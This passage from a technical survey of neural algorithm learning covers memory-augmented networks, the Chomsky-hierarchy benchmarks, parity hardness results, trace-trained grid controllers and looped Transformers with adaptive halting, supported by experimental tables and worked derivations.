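| Masking and sharpening | 10.5% ± 1.9 |
| Masking and erasure | 9.5% ± 1.6 |
| All three | 11.0% ± 3.8 |

Masking accounts for most of the gain. Sharpening did not help here, probably because the relevant sentences in a story are rarely next to each other, so following the order of writes to memory helps little. Sharpening also slowed learning on associative recall, and Csordás and Schmidhuber advised treating it as optional and testing it on each task. Differences of one or two points in this table could be due to chance. Training settings matter too, since the unmodified machine had a mean error of only 12.8% in Rae and colleagues'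 experiments.

### Training runs that ignore the memory

In *Robust and Scalable Differentiable Neural Computer for Question Answering* (2018), Franke, Niehues and Waibel trained the Differentiable Neural Computer several times with the same settings but different starting weights. Only some runs converged, and in the others the memory had almost no influence on the answers.

They traced this to the direct connection between the controller and the output. At the start of training, the memory returns mostly noise, while the controller can quickly learn to answer some questions by itself. Gradient descent therefore strengthens the direct connection, and the memory may never become useful.

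Franke and colleagues applied 10% dropout to the direct connection to make the network rely more on the memory during training. They also added layer normalisation, which rescales the network's signals to a standard mean and spread. They removed the temporal links because the trained machines hardly used them to answer questions. Without the links, the machine needed 30% to 70% less memory and 10% to 50% less computing time. Together, the changes reduced the error by about 80% and the variance between runs by up to 90%.

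On one of the 20 question types, a model can learn a shortcut. The question asks for an animal's colour, which the model has to infer from another animal of the same species. But the right colour often appears more than once in the story, so choosing the most frequent colour is correct more than half the time. Almost every model in these studies had an error of about 50% on this question. Franke and colleagues first trained their model on stories in which all the colours differed, then on the original ones, and it solved all 20 types. The architecture could therefore solve the problem, but training only on the original stories led it away from the solution.

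Liang, Fang and colleagues (2023) still listed slow convergence and poor robustness in tests among the weaknesses of the original differentiable neural computer. They proposed another redesign in *A Brain-inspired Memory Transformation based Differentiable Neural Computer for Reasoning-based Question Answering*.

### Stacks, tapes and the Chomsky hierarchy

The studies so far used a few tasks, most of them chosen to suit memory networks. Delétang and colleagues chose theirs from the Chomsky hierarchy, which ranks problems by the kind of memory they require. Regular problems need only a fixed number of states, context-free problems need a stack, and context-sensitive problems need a tape whose length is limited by the input's size. Researchers can therefore predict which networks should succeed on each task.

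They gave the same simple recurrent controller either a soft stack or a soft tape. The stack network mixes three actions: push, pop and do nothing. The tape network can write and then move one cell left, move one cell right or stay put. It can also jump left or right by exactly the length of the input, a built-in operation that suits tasks such as duplicating a string. The scores below are the percentage of correct symbols on inputs longer than those in training, with the best run first and the mean over seeds in brackets:

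| Task | Memory required | Stack network | Tape network | LSTM | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity of a string | Fixed | 100 (100) | 100 (100) | 100 (100) | 52 (50) |
| Reverse a string | Stack | 100 (96) | 100 (91) | 61 (60) | 62 (56) |
| Carry out stack commands | Stack | 100 (94) | 100 (67) | 59 (58) | 58 (51) |
| Arithmetic with brackets | Stack | 96 (76) | 95 (61) | 59 (53) | 33 (28) |
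| Duplicate a string | Tape | 53 (52) | 100 (90) | 58 (57) | 53 (53) |
| Binary addition | Tape | 53 (51) | 100 (74) | 56 (55) | 54 (52) |
| Sort five kinds of symbol | Counters | 78 (57) | 71 (34) | 99 (79) | 92 (36) |

Delétang and colleagues counted a task as solved if a network's best run scored at least 90%. The tape network solved 11 of the 15 tasks, the stack network seven, the LSTM five and the Transformer two. The LSTM solved the sorting task because it can count, and sorting five kinds of symbol only requires counting each kind. The Transformers probably failed on longer inputs because their position encodings took values that had not occurred in training.

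The tape network's advantage is much smaller in the mean scores, by which it and the stack network each solved six tasks. Both networks could learn to carry out stack commands perfectly, but the tape network averaged 67% and the stack network 94%. Delétang and colleagues suggested that the right sequence of tape actions is long and hard to find. The best scores also favour the tape network because they come from 180 runs per task, compared with 30 for the stack network. The additional runs varied the number of tapes and of extra computing steps.

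These results show a trade-off between expressiveness and trainability more directly than most comparisons, because the two networks share a controller. The tape made training less reliable on tasks that a stack could handle, but without it the network could not learn duplication or addition. Even with the right memory, a network needs suitable training examples. When Delétang and colleagues trained the stack network to reverse strings of fewer than ten symbols, it memorised them and failed on longer ones.

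### The Parallelizable Neural Turing Machine, 2026

Faria and Candido Junior removed more from the Neural Turing Machine than any earlier redesign did. Their Parallelizable Neural Turing Machine has no content lookup, interpolation gate, sharpening step or erase vector, and its controller has no hidden state. At each step, each head's movement is a weighted mix of moving left, staying put and moving right. Each write head has its own part of every memory cell, so the heads cannot overwrite one another's data.

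The simplified machine's controller computes the shifts and the new content from the current input alone, whereas the original controller also uses its hidden state and the last vector it read. The original therefore can't compute step 100 until it has the result of step 99. The simplified machine can compute all its control signals as soon as the input is available, and can then compute many steps at once with a parallel scan.

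A scan works for any calculation of the form v(t) = α(t)·v(t−1) + β(t), where every α and β is available in advance. Two steps combine into one of the same form:

v(2) = α(2)·α(1)·v(0) + α(2)·β(1) + β(2)

Separate processors can combine neighbouring steps in pairs, then combine those pairs, and so on. With enough processors, 1,024 steps take about ten rounds. Each entry of a memory cell follows this pattern, where α is 1 minus the cell's address weight and β is that weight times the new content.

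The addresses need another method because each shift spreads weight between neighbouring cells. If two shifts each move 0.9 of the weight forward one cell and leave 0.1 in place, together they move 0.81 forward two cells, move 0.18 forward one cell and leave 0.01 in place. A Fourier transform turns this combination into ordinary multiplication. The software multiplies the transformed shifts by adding their logarithms, a sum that a scan can also compute, and then transforms the results back into addresses.

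Without a hidden state, the machine has to keep track of its progress through its own output, which it receives as input at the next step. To find whether a string contains an odd number of a's, it writes 1 after each symbol if the count so far is odd and 0 if it is even. For the string "aaba", it writes 1, 0, 0, 1. At each step, it needs only the last digit it wrote and the next symbol of the string, which a read head fetches from memory. Faria and Candido Junior argue that this loop lets the simplified machine represent the same computations as the original.

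### More perfect runs, but a lower average

The experiments used six tasks: parity, following moves around a five-position circle, reversing a string, duplicating a string, arithmetic modulo 5 and binary addition. For parity, the circle task and modular arithmetic, the required output included intermediate steps. Faria and Candido Junior trained each architecture on inputs of up to 40 symbols, with ten seeds per task, and tested it on inputs of 41 to 120 symbols. An answer counted only if every output symbol was correct.

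| Measure | Stabilised Neural Turing Machine | Parallelizable version |
|---|---|---|
| Best run on every task | 100% | 100% |
| Share of runs with perfect accuracy | 35% | 55% |
| Mean accuracy | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| Standard deviation | 0.11 | 0.14 |

The best LSTM runs scored no more than 0.14 on any task, and the best Transformer runs no more than 0.65. On average, 55% of the simplified machine's runs were perfect, compared with 35% of the original's. With 60 runs per machine, a gap this large would arise by chance only about 3% of the time. At these rates, it takes four runs of the simplified machine, or seven of the original, to have a 95% chance of at least one perfect run.

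The simplified machine's mean was lower because its failures were more severe. In many runs, its accuracy fell to zero between 70 and 120 symbols, while the original usually still got some answers right. This may be because the simplified machine lacks sharpening. Instead, during testing, it sets any shift weight below 0.01 to zero. If a head leaks 0.5% of its weight at each step, this removes the leak. A leak of 1.1% is above the threshold and remains, so after 120 steps only 27% of the weight has made every move correctly. A small difference in trained weights can therefore determine whether a run is perfect or useless. Which machine is more trainable depends on whether the user wants an exact algorithm and can discard failed runs, or needs a single run to be mostly right.

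The simplified machine was 3.6 to 18.5 times as fast as the original when it processed a complete sequence in parallel, and the advantage grew with the sequence's length. It processed 65,536 steps in 0.28 seconds, while the original took 5.2. The simplified machine took 4.0 seconds when it ran one step at a time, so most of the gain comes from parallel execution. The speed is useful in training, when the correct outputs are available, but not when the machine has to generate each output before it can process the next step. Parallel execution also needs memory in proportion to the sequence's length.

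The higher share of perfect runs is evidence that removing expressive power can make training more reliable, but it does not show which removal helped. In these experiments, a small recurrent layer, also computed by scans, came before the simplified machine and gave it a summary of earlier inputs. The machine therefore still had some recurrent state, as well as extra layers that the original lacked. Adding a mechanism can also improve training, as Csordás and Schmidhuber's mask did even though it gave the controller more to learn.

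The simplified machine also relies on its training data for part of what the original controller did. It learns state-tracking tasks such as parity from examples that include the intermediate answers. Faria and Candido Junior expect it to struggle when those answers are missing or unreliable, whereas the original controller could in principle learn to track them in its hidden state.

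## How much of the computation the examples must show, 2017–2026

The Neural Turing Machine learned from problems and answers alone. Its parallelizable successor needed intermediate answers to learn parity, and the Neural Programmer-Interpreter needed a record of every call. Two theoretical limits affect how much the examples must show. Gold's 1967 theorem concerns whether examples determine the algorithm, even for a learner with unlimited computing power. Gradient hardness can prevent training from finding an algorithm even when the examples do determine it.

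### Whether the examples determine the algorithm

E. Mark Gold studied how a learner could infer a language from examples, and he defined success as learning in the limit. The learner receives examples one at a time and proposes a program after each. It succeeds if it makes finitely many wrong proposals and then keeps to a correct program. It must do this for every function in a given class and for any order of examples in which each input eventually appears. It does not have to detect when it has reached a correct program.

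Gold proved that no algorithm can learn all computable functions in this way from inputs and outputs. For any proposed learner, an opponent can construct a computable function that it fails to learn. The opponent gives 0 as the output for each input until the learner proposes a program that also gives 0 for the next input. The learner must eventually do this, because the remaining outputs might all be 0, and it would have to learn that function too. The opponent then makes the next output 1, so the proposed program is wrong, and goes back to 0s until the learner predicts another 0. The learner therefore makes infinitely many wrong proposals, but the function is computable because the opponent follows a fixed procedure. As Papazov and colleagues note, Gold also ruled out success for a learner that chooses its own inputs.

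The theorem concerns a very large class of functions and does not hold for some smaller classes. Papazov and Flammarion (2025) proved in *Learning Algorithms in the Limit* that answers alone are enough to learn functions computable in polynomial time, where the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. The learner can go through a list of all programs, each paired with a time limit, and propose the first one that gives every known answer within its limit. Each wrong program eventually contradicts an example, and the time limit keeps the learner from waiting forever for a program that never stops. They also proved that all computable functions are learnable if each example comes with a rough upper bound on the number of steps.

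Gold's theorem matters for a training method that is supposed to work for every algorithm. It does not explain why a network fails to learn addition, multiplication or sorting, which all take polynomial time. Learning in the limit is a weak guarantee, because the number of programs to check grows exponentially with program length.

### Whether gradient descent can find it

Hidden parity is the standard example of gradient hardness. The learner must predict whether a hidden subset of the d input bits contains an odd or even number of ones. Each example gives a linear equation modulo 2, so slightly more than d random examples are usually enough to determine the subset. Gaussian elimination then finds it in about d³ operations. For 30 bits, that is roughly 27,000 operations to find one subset among about a billion.

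In *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017) trained a network to compute parities of d bits. Its one hidden layer had 10d units, more than enough to express any such parity, but its accuracy fell as d increased, and at around 30 bits it never rose above chance.

To see why, write the two answers as 1 and −1. Two different parities agree on exactly half of all inputs, so they are uncorrelated. If training minimises the squared error, only one part of the gradient depends on the hidden subset. It is the correlation between the correct answer and the change in the network's output when a weight changes. A single function cannot correlate strongly with many mutually uncorrelated functions, because its squared correlations with all of them add up to no more than its own mean square. Averaging over the 2^d parities gives

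variance of the gradient across parities ≤ G² / 2^d

where G is the typical size of the gradient of the network's output. For 30 bits, the part of the gradient that depends on the subset is typically no larger than G/33,000. For 100 bits it is about G/10^15, far below the rounding error of 32-bit arithmetic. The bound holds for every architecture, so a larger network does not help. In the parity chain, by contrast, gradient descent settled into wrong solutions that soft execution had created.

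Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness*, asked whether wrong solutions of that kind also explain the difficulty of parity. They studied tree tensor networks, simple models in which each node multiplies and adds the outputs of its branches. These networks can compute any logical formula that uses each input once, including parity. They proved that every local minimum of the error is also a global minimum if the weights are as small as possible for the function they compute. Gradient descent with very small steps preserves this condition once it holds. Even without the condition, every imperfect setting of the weights has a path to lower error along which the error never rises.

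The error surface can still be extremely flat. For the parity of n bits, Furman and colleagues examined the point where every weight is ½ and the network gives both answers equal support. Moving up to a small distance r from this point can reduce the error by at most a constant times r^(n/2+1). With 64 bits the exponent is 33, so at r = 0.1 the error can fall by at most 10^−33 times the constant. They suggest that flat regions like this one explain why hard targets are hard to learn. They proved that the region is flat, but not how long training would take to leave it.

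These results do not prove that any particular task is hard. The bound for hidden parity is an average over all subsets, and it rules out a training procedure that works for most of them. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues noted that the problem is not difficult when the subset is known in advance. For instance, an LSTM learned the parity of a whole string in tests by Delétang and colleagues. An ordinary network of modest size can express every parity, so it can express targets that gradient descent cannot find efficiently. But as Furman and colleagues note, most of its other targets may still be learnable. Extra expressiveness therefore adds hard targets without necessarily making the easy ones harder. Because addition is a single function, only experiments or an analysis of addition itself can show whether training finds it.

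The hardness also depends on the training method. The hardness proofs assume a small error in every gradient. Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, observed that the best-known version of the result holds only if an adversary chooses these errors. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) proves that gradient descent on small batches can learn parities in polynomial time from specially designed starting weights that do not depend on the hidden subset. The gradient from a single example carries information about that example that is lost when gradients are averaged over all inputs.

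### Why intermediate steps help

Suppose the hidden subset of a 30-bit input consists of four bits with the values 1, 0, 1 and 1. The running parity, starting with the first bit and updated after each of the others, is 1, 1, 0, 1. Each update depends on only two bits, the previous parity and one new input. Thirty bits have 435 pairs, compared with about a billion (2^30) subsets. Replacing 2^30 with 435 in the bound above raises the largest possible signal from G/33,000 to G/21, although this does not guarantee that training will use the stronger signal.

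Wies, Levine and Shashua (2022), in *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks*, proved that training on intermediate steps can make parity easier to learn. In their version, the answer is the parity of half of the d input bits. The intermediate steps combine these bits in pairs, then combine the results in pairs until one remains. A simple recurrent network reads the input and then the intermediate parities. During training it receives the correct earlier parities whatever it predicted, a practice called teacher forcing. The number of updates it needs to learn the task grows polynomially with d. Without the intermediate parities, full gradient descent needs exponentially many.

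The proof assumes a very wide network in which training changes only the recurrent weights, while the input and output weights keep their random starting values. Each step may depend on only a few earlier values, because the number of examples required grows exponentially with the number of values a step depends on. When the trained network runs alone, its chance of a wrong answer is at most the sum of its error rates at each step. With 32 relevant bits there are 31 steps, so an error rate of 0.1% per step gives at most a 3.1% chance of a wrong answer.

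Wies and colleagues extended the result to every function computable in polynomial time. A circuit of simple logic gates can compute any such function, and the intermediate labels are the outputs of all the gates. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, some of these functions cannot be learned by any polynomial-time method without the labels, so the difficulty is not always specific to gradient descent. But anyone who can supply these labels already has the circuit. Wies and colleagues left open whether a small, fixed number of intermediate results could help as much.

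They also trained a Transformer the size of BERT-base, a widely used language model from 2018. It easily learned the 32-bit task with intermediate parities, but without them it had made no progress after more than two million updates.

Kim and Suzuki analysed a one-layer Transformer, where it is easier to see what information the gradient carries. They write bits as 1 and −1. For each intermediate parity, the model averages the earlier values using trained attention weights, then applies a fixed function that turns 1 and −1 into 1 and turns 0 into −1. Training only has to learn which two bits to attend to. If all the attention is on the right two, their average is 0 when they differ and 1 or −1 when they agree, so the function returns their parity.

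The product of the two bits and the correct result is 1 in every example for the right pair, but 1 or −1 at random for a wrong pair. Over 10,000 examples, these products add up to 10,000 for the right pair and typically to about 100 in magnitude for a wrong one. Kim and Suzuki proved that one gradient update is enough to learn any parity, given somewhat more than d² examples, a suitable learning rate and teacher forcing.

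Without teacher forcing, mistakes in early steps spoil the later ones. Kim and Suzuki added a check that blocks each level of the calculation until the level below it produces informative results. The model then learns one level per update, so 32 relevant bits take five updates. They tested these ideas on 64-bit inputs with 32 relevant bits, using 100,000 examples and smaller learning rates than in the proofs:

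| Training | Result |
|---|---|
| Final answer only | No better than guessing |
| Intermediate parities, neither teacher forcing nor checks | Early steps improved, but final answers stayed at chance |
| Intermediate parities with teacher forcing | Solved |
| Intermediate parities with checks | Solved |

Intermediate labels alone were therefore not enough, since training also had to stop early errors from spreading. The model also had a built-in function for the parity of two bits, so the theorem covers learning which values to combine but not learning the operation itself. *How Transformers Learn Regular Language Recognition* (2025) proves a related result for the parity of a whole string, again with teacher forcing. It also describes a Transformer trained to decide whether the first and last symbols of a string match. Comparing two symbols is one step of a running parity, so applying this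 model repeatedly can compute parity without further training.

Intermediate labels can also help with perception. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues showed a network several small images of sloping lines and asked for the parity of the slopes. A network trained only on the final answer learned much more slowly than one also given the slope of each line, and it made no progress when each example contained enough images. This weakens one argument for differentiable interpreters, that the error in a final answer can train an image recogniser and a program together. That error may be too weak a training signal when the answer depends on many images.

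### Visible actions and hidden states

In 2026, Papazov and colleagues trained controllers on traces that show every action of an expert program but none of its internal states. The controller works on an unlimited two-dimensional grid with one symbol in each cell. At each step it reads the symbol in its current cell, writes a symbol there, and either moves to a neighbouring cell or stops. The expert is a hand-written program with finitely many states that does schoolbook arithmetic on the grid. Its next action depends on both the symbol and its state, which might record that it is carrying a 1. The controller has to infer this state from earlier reads. Unlike the expert's traces, a call-level trace for the Neural Programmer-Interpreter names each subprogram and marks where it begins and ends.

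Traces of this kind avoid Gold's limit because all the working memory is visible on the grid, and only a finite table of states and transitions remains hidden. Papazov and Flammarion proved that a learner that searches all such tables eventually finds a correct one for any computable function. However, the search takes exponential time, and they also proved that no general method can learn every target from a polynomial amount of trace data. Papazov and colleagues instead used gradient descent, which is not guaranteed to find a correct solution.

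Their controller stores a list of numbers h and has a separate set of matrices A, B and C for each symbol x that it can read:

h(t) = A[x(t)]·h(t−1)

write scores = B[x(t)]·h(t−1)

move scores = C[x(t)]·h(t−1)

The controller carries out the write and the move with the highest scores. With d numbers in h, it can exactly imitate any expert that has d states by storing a 1 for the current state and a 0 for each of the others. For example, it can track parity with two numbers if A[0] leaves them unchanged and A[1] swaps them. Starting from (1, 0) for "even" and reading 1, 1, 0, 1, the controller ends at (0, 1) for "odd".

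The equations contain no squashing function, so a parallel scan can combine the steps, as in the Parallelizable Neural Turing Machine. Training reduces the squared difference between the scores and the expert's actions. The A matrices start as identity matrices, which initially pass h through any number of steps unchanged. The researchers used no curriculum. They tried nine training schedules per task, which differed in the number of updates and in how long the learning rate took to rise to its peak:

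| Task | Expert's states | Controller's weights | Training traces | Longest training numbers | Longest test numbers | Schedules that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary addition | 11 | 891 | 25 | 3 digits | 5,000 digits | 5 of 9 |
| Decimal addition | 19 | 8,227 | 250 | 3 digits | 5,000 digits | 5 of 9 |
| Binary multiplication | 32 | 5,280 | 100 | 5 digits | 1,000 digits | 3 of 9 |
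| Decimal multiplication | 108 | 162,108 | 10,000 | 5 digits | 1,000 digits | 2 of 9 |

A schedule succeeded only if the controller took every action correctly at the longest test length, both for ten random pairs of numbers and for every pair of numbers made of one repeated digit. The expert moves back and forth between digits, so adding two 5,000-digit numbers made of nines takes 50,070,010 steps. A controller with an independent one-in-100-million chance of error at each step would complete only about 61% of such sums without an error.

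All nine binary addition runs passed the random tests at 5,000 digits, but four failed on repeated digits. Random tests had similarly missed the Neural GPU's mistakes. Longer training did not always help. In one binary addition run, the longest length that passed both tests was 2,630 digits after 200,000 updates, 1,062 after 300,000 and 5,000 after 400,000. For each task, all runs in the table used the same starting weights and training data, so the last column is not a success rate across seeds.

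Simple recurrent networks and GRUs trained on binary traces also reached 5,000 digits in addition and 1,000 in multiplication, so the method does not depend on the linear controller. But visible actions are not always enough, since Zaremba and colleagues gave controllers the correct moves in 2015 and those controllers still failed on longer inputs. The 2026 recurrent controllers had only 32 or 64 hidden units and could leave marks on the grid, which may have made counting steps harder or less useful, but the experiments did not isolate the cause of the difference.

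### A learned interpreter

Papazov and colleagues also trained a controller to run other programs. They write a Turing machine's transition table on the grid, next to its input, and a 15-state expert executes the table line by line. Three movable bookmarks let the expert jump between the table and the simulated tape. The controller has 4,335 weights and was trained on 75 traces, covering five Turing machines on inputs of up to five symbols.

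The trained controller ran all ten test programs on inputs of 500 symbols, including five not seen in training, such as copying and reversing a string. Two of the programs seen in training were also enlarged to about 500 and 2,000 states. The longest run took 15,316,822 steps, and the weights stayed the same throughout. The universal network that Siegelmann and Sontag described in 1992 also received its program as data, but they worked out its weights by hand. All three training runs with 500,000 updates passed all ten tests, while those with half as many passed eight or nine.

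### From a trained controller to a proof

Success at 5,000 digits does not prove that a controller works at every length. Papazov and colleagues showed that no general procedure can calculate, for every pair of controllers, a test length up to which agreement guarantees agreement at all lengths. They also built faulty controllers for binary addition and multiplication that match the expert on every input of the training lengths but stop too early on longer ones. The faulty controllers need only 14 states for addition and 38 for multiplication, compared with the experts' 11 and 32.

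Even complete data at the training lengths would therefore not determine the algorithm. Some of the trained controllers were large enough to express these faulty rules, yet most of them learned to handle the longest tests. Gradient descent seems to tend to find rules that also work at longer lengths, at least with this design and these starting weights, but the researchers do not know why.

To prove a controller correct, they first extracted a small table of states from it. One method runs the controller on random inputs and records h at every step. It groups nearby values of h into states, then merges states until each state and symbol determine a single next state. If the merged states have different actions, the method starts again with tighter groups. For binary addition, this produced 22 states, twice as many as the expert has.

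The other method uses a softmax version of the controller, in which every column of A, B and C is a list of probabilities. Normal training is followed by 5,000 updates with a growing penalty of 1 − Σp² on each list. This penalty is zero only when one option has all the probability. Keeping the most probable option in each column then gives a table of definite transitions. Kurach and colleagues had suggested a similar late penalty for the Neural Random-Access Machine, whose solutions to most of the hard tasks failed after discretisation. In the 2026 experiments, the discretised controllers were exactly correct on binary addition, binary multiplication and the interpreter.

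The two methods led to eight proofs of correctness, five from grouped states and three from softmax controllers. Each proof matches the extracted states to phases of the expert's algorithm and shows that every permitted step produces the same action and preserves the match, so by induction the two agree for any number of steps. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrote the proofs. The researchers verified the arguments, and software checked the finite lists of transitions. Cai and colleagues had already proved a trained Neural Programmer-Interpreter correct for addition and sorting. The new proofs extend to multiplication and to a learned interpreter for every binary Turing machine, and the training traces contained no subprogram labels.

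The proofs apply to the extracted tables, and extending them to the neural controllers requires further assumptions. For grouped states, the assumption is that no further input would change the table. The interpreter's table stopped changing after 23 of 100 sampled runs, which supports this assumption. The table for decimal multiplication last changed at run 1,870 of 2,000, so the evidence there is much weaker. For a softmax controller, h must stay close enough to a single definite state that the remaining blur and rounding errors never change an action. The researchers measured how sharp the probabilities had become but did not prove that h stays close enough in runs of every length.

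The softmax version also failed on decimal addition and multiplication, where it could not fit even very small training sets. Its probabilities quickly came close to 0 or 1, where a softmax has almost no slope, so learning stopped. This easier way to get a readable program has so far worked only for the smaller tasks.

Like the Neural Programmer-Interpreter, all these controllers need an expert that knows the algorithm and supplies the correct action at every step. For arithmetic, a person had to write the schoolbook method as a complete program for the grid, with 108 states for decimal multiplication. But hiding those states from the controller makes the traces closer to what an observer could record of a person at work.

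## Transformers that repeat layers and learn when to stop, 2018–2026

An ordinary Transformer takes a fixed number of sequential steps before each output, whereas a controller that moves around a grid can keep working for millions of steps. The Transformer represents each input symbol, or token, as a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer applies attention, a soft lookup in which every position collects a weighted mixture of vectors from other positions, and then applies a small feedforward network at each position. A 24-layer Transformer therefore performs 24 rounds of computation, each building on the last, however long the input is.

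Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu (2026), in *The Topological Trouble With Transformers*, explain why a fixed number of layers limits state tracking, the repeated updating of a value as new information arrives. If each state depends on the previous one in an arbitrary way, each has to appear in a higher layer than the last, so a long enough sequence of updates runs out of layers. A looped Transformer gains depth by repeating the same layers. Sesodia, Sock and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Loop*, trace the idea to the Universal Transformer of 2018, which also learned when to stop.

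### The loop and the stopping rule

A common form of the loop is

h(t+1) = F(h(t) + e)

where e holds the input vectors, h(t) holds the vectors after t loops, and F is a block of one or more layers with the same weights every time. Adding e in each loop keeps the input available. A block of four layers repeated eight times is as deep as a 32-layer Transformer but stores the weights of only four layers.

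The Universal Transformer's stopping rule comes from Graves (2016), in *Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks*. After each repetition n, an extra unit outputs a halting value a(n) between 0 and 1. The network adds up these values and stops at the first step N where the total reaches 0.99. Each earlier step gets its halting value as a weight, and the last step gets the remainder:

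R = 1 − [a(1) + … + a(N−1)]

The final output and state are weighted averages of the outputs and states at all N steps. If the halting values are 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.6, the running total is 0.2, 0.5, 0.9 and 1.5, so the network stops after step 4. The weights are then 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.1, and if the four outputs are 3, 5, 6 and 7, the final output is 5.2.

Without a penalty, such a network tends to run for as many steps as it can, so Graves added τ·(N + R) to the loss. In the example, N + R is 4.1. The step count N changes abruptly, so training treats it as constant and reduces R by raising the earlier halting values. If a(2) and a(3) rise to 0.35 and 0.45, the halting values add up to 1 by step 3, and N + R falls to 3.45.

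Graves tested the rule on the parity of up to 64 bits, presented all at once, with 20 runs for each value of τ. Without the rule, a simple recurrent network had an average error of almost 40%, where guessing gives 50%. With τ at 0.03 or below, the average error was under 5%, but the results depended heavily on τ, which a researcher has to choose by hand. When the penalty was on the expected number of steps instead, networks avoided it by putting nearly all the weight on step 1. They kept computing and made the last state so large that it dominated the mixture despite its tiny weight.

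*Learning to Reason With Adaptive Computation* (2016) describes the method as a differentiable while loop, which makes it a form of learned control flow. *PonderNet* (2021) changed the rule to weight the losses at different steps by the halting probabilities, as the Neural Random-Access Machine does, instead of mixing the outputs. Many recent looped Transformers use this version.

### What loops can compute and what they learn

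In theory, looping adds considerable power. Mozer and colleagues cite a proof that a depth proportional to the logarithm of the input's length is enough to recognise any regular language. But they note that the proof shows only that such solutions can be constructed, and they add that any fixed number of loops still limits how long a network can track an arbitrary state. Another construction reproduces m written-out reasoning steps in m loops. According to the survey *Looped Transformers* (Le, Doan and colleagues, 2026), it also needs m extra token positions, longer vectors and more attention heads, so its power does not come from repetition alone.

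Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?*, examined which algorithm networks learn. Each input token was a permutation, a way of rearranging four or five objects, and the network had to output the combined effect of all the permutations up to each position. The trained networks worked from left to right, solving a fixed number of new positions in each loop. Combining neighbours in pairs, then pairs of pairs, would have taken a number of loops logarithmic in the sequence length.

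Looped Transformers trained with as many loops as tokens learned to solve one position per loop. With half as many loops they learned to solve two per loop, and with a quarter as many, four. Gradient descent therefore found procedures just fast enough to finish in the number of loops used in training. Ordinary Transformers, which have separate weights in every layer, learned the parallel method on the same kind of task, so sharing weights changed which algorithm the networks learned.

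Extra loops at test time helped up to a point. Networks trained with about eight loops on 32-token inputs were correct on 69% of positions after eight loops and 97% after 16, because the extra loops gave later positions more time. After 48 loops, accuracy had fallen to 78%.

Theoretical difficulty was a poor guide to trainability. Composing sequences of the 60 even permutations of five objects is in the same complexity class as composing sequences of all 120. With some random seeds, training solved the first problem completely, but it stalled on the second because the network had to learn how any two of the 120 permutations combine while also learning to carry results forward. Teaching the combinations first removed this obstacle. In one series, most runs from random starting weights failed, while all four that started from a network trained with a different loop schedule succeeded.

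Sesodia and colleagues compared a looped network with one that had separate weights in every layer. The input listed the links of a 16-node cycle in shuffled order, and the network had to follow them for up to 15 hops. The looped network repeated a four-layer block eight times, while the other had 32 different layers and eight times as many weights. At a learning rate of 0.001, the looped network solved the task with all five seeds, while the 32-layer network failed with all five. At 0.0003, the looped network succeeded with five seeds and the 32-layer network with four. At 0.0001, each succeeded with one.

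The 32-layer network can express a much larger range of functions, so its failures at the higher learning rate were due to training. Looping made training succeed over a wider range of settings, but the looped networks still did not solve longer chains. On cycles of 32 nodes, three looped networks mastered chains of six, zero and one hops respectively, while all three 32-layer networks mastered only chains of one hop.

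### Computing an answer, keeping it and using it

A looped network can run for longer than it did in training, but it may lose an answer it has already found. In *Learning to Compute Is Not Learning to Retain or Reuse*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave networks the transition table of a small finite-state machine, followed by up to 32 input symbols. The networks had to report the machine's final state and output. They ran one loop per symbol in training and up to 96 loops in tests.

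Networks trained only on the last position had 100% accuracy at loop 32, 61% at loop 33 and 22% at loop 64. Their training had never required them to keep an answer after computing it. Supervising one randomly chosen position per example instead, still at the last loop, raised accuracy at loop 64 to 99.8%. The network computes position 5 at loop 5, so an example that checks this position at loop 32 trains it to keep the answer for 27 loops. Varying the number of training loops also helped. Accuracy at loop 64 was 85.6% when training used a random number of loops from 32 to 40, compared with 30.0% when it always used 36.

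The networks that failed to retain their answers had still learned the right procedure. Zhou and colleagues replaced the vector at position 8 after loop 8 with the corresponding vector from a run on a different input. In all ten networks, the run then followed the other input's correct sequence through the remaining 24 symbols for each of the 237 informative pairs.

The same study found a problem with stopping each position separately. When a position in the Universal Transformer halts, the network copies its vector unchanged into all later loops. Zhou and colleagues froze each position as soon as its answer became correct, which cut final accuracy from 100% to 4.1%, even in networks that kept their answers well. Freezing each position two loops later restored accuracy to 99.8%. Later positions evidently needed updates made to earlier vectors after the answers in those vectors were already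 readable. The main experiments cover one artificial task, with three seeds for some comparisons, but a published maze-solving network behaved similarly. It solved none of 32 mazes with immediate freezing and all of them with a delay of four loops.

Longer inputs cause further errors. In *Beyond the Training Horizon*, Liang, Jin and Pan (2026) trained looped Transformers to follow up to 11 relations from a starting entity in a small knowledge graph, for a maximum of 12 input tokens. One design, with as many loops as tokens, kept the current entity at a fixed position and read the next relation in each loop. On 15-token inputs, the researchers could still read every intermediate entity correctly. A second design, whose number of training loops did not depend on input length, passed the entity from position to position. Its peak probabilities for the correct intermediate entities were about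 0.95 to 1.00 within the training range and about 0.90 to 0.92 for the next two steps.

On much longer inputs, both designs failed because their internal signals decayed and they rarely corrected small errors. In the first design, one such signal marks whether the network has already used a relation. Liang and colleagues took the relation needed at step 14 of a 20-token input and replaced its vector with the "used" version, and accuracy at that step fell to 9.4%. Adding back the average difference between unused and used vectors, measured at earlier positions, raised it to 93.8%. The procedure therefore still worked beyond the training length, as long as the signal controlling it stayed intact.

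### Parcae: keeping the loop from exploding

Looped language models also have the older problem of unstable training. Prairie, Novack and colleagues (2026), in *Parcae*, first rewrote the loop to show where the instability comes from:

h(t+1) = A·h(t) + B·e + R(h(t), e)

A sets how much of the old state carries over, B sets how the input enters, and R is the contribution of the Transformer layers. Without R, T loops multiply the starting state by A^T. If A stretches part of the state by a factor of 1.5, 16 loops enlarge that part about 657-fold. Earlier designs either fixed the factor at 1 or learned A without constraints. The largest factor reached 1 or more in the runs that diverged and stayed below 1 in those that converged.

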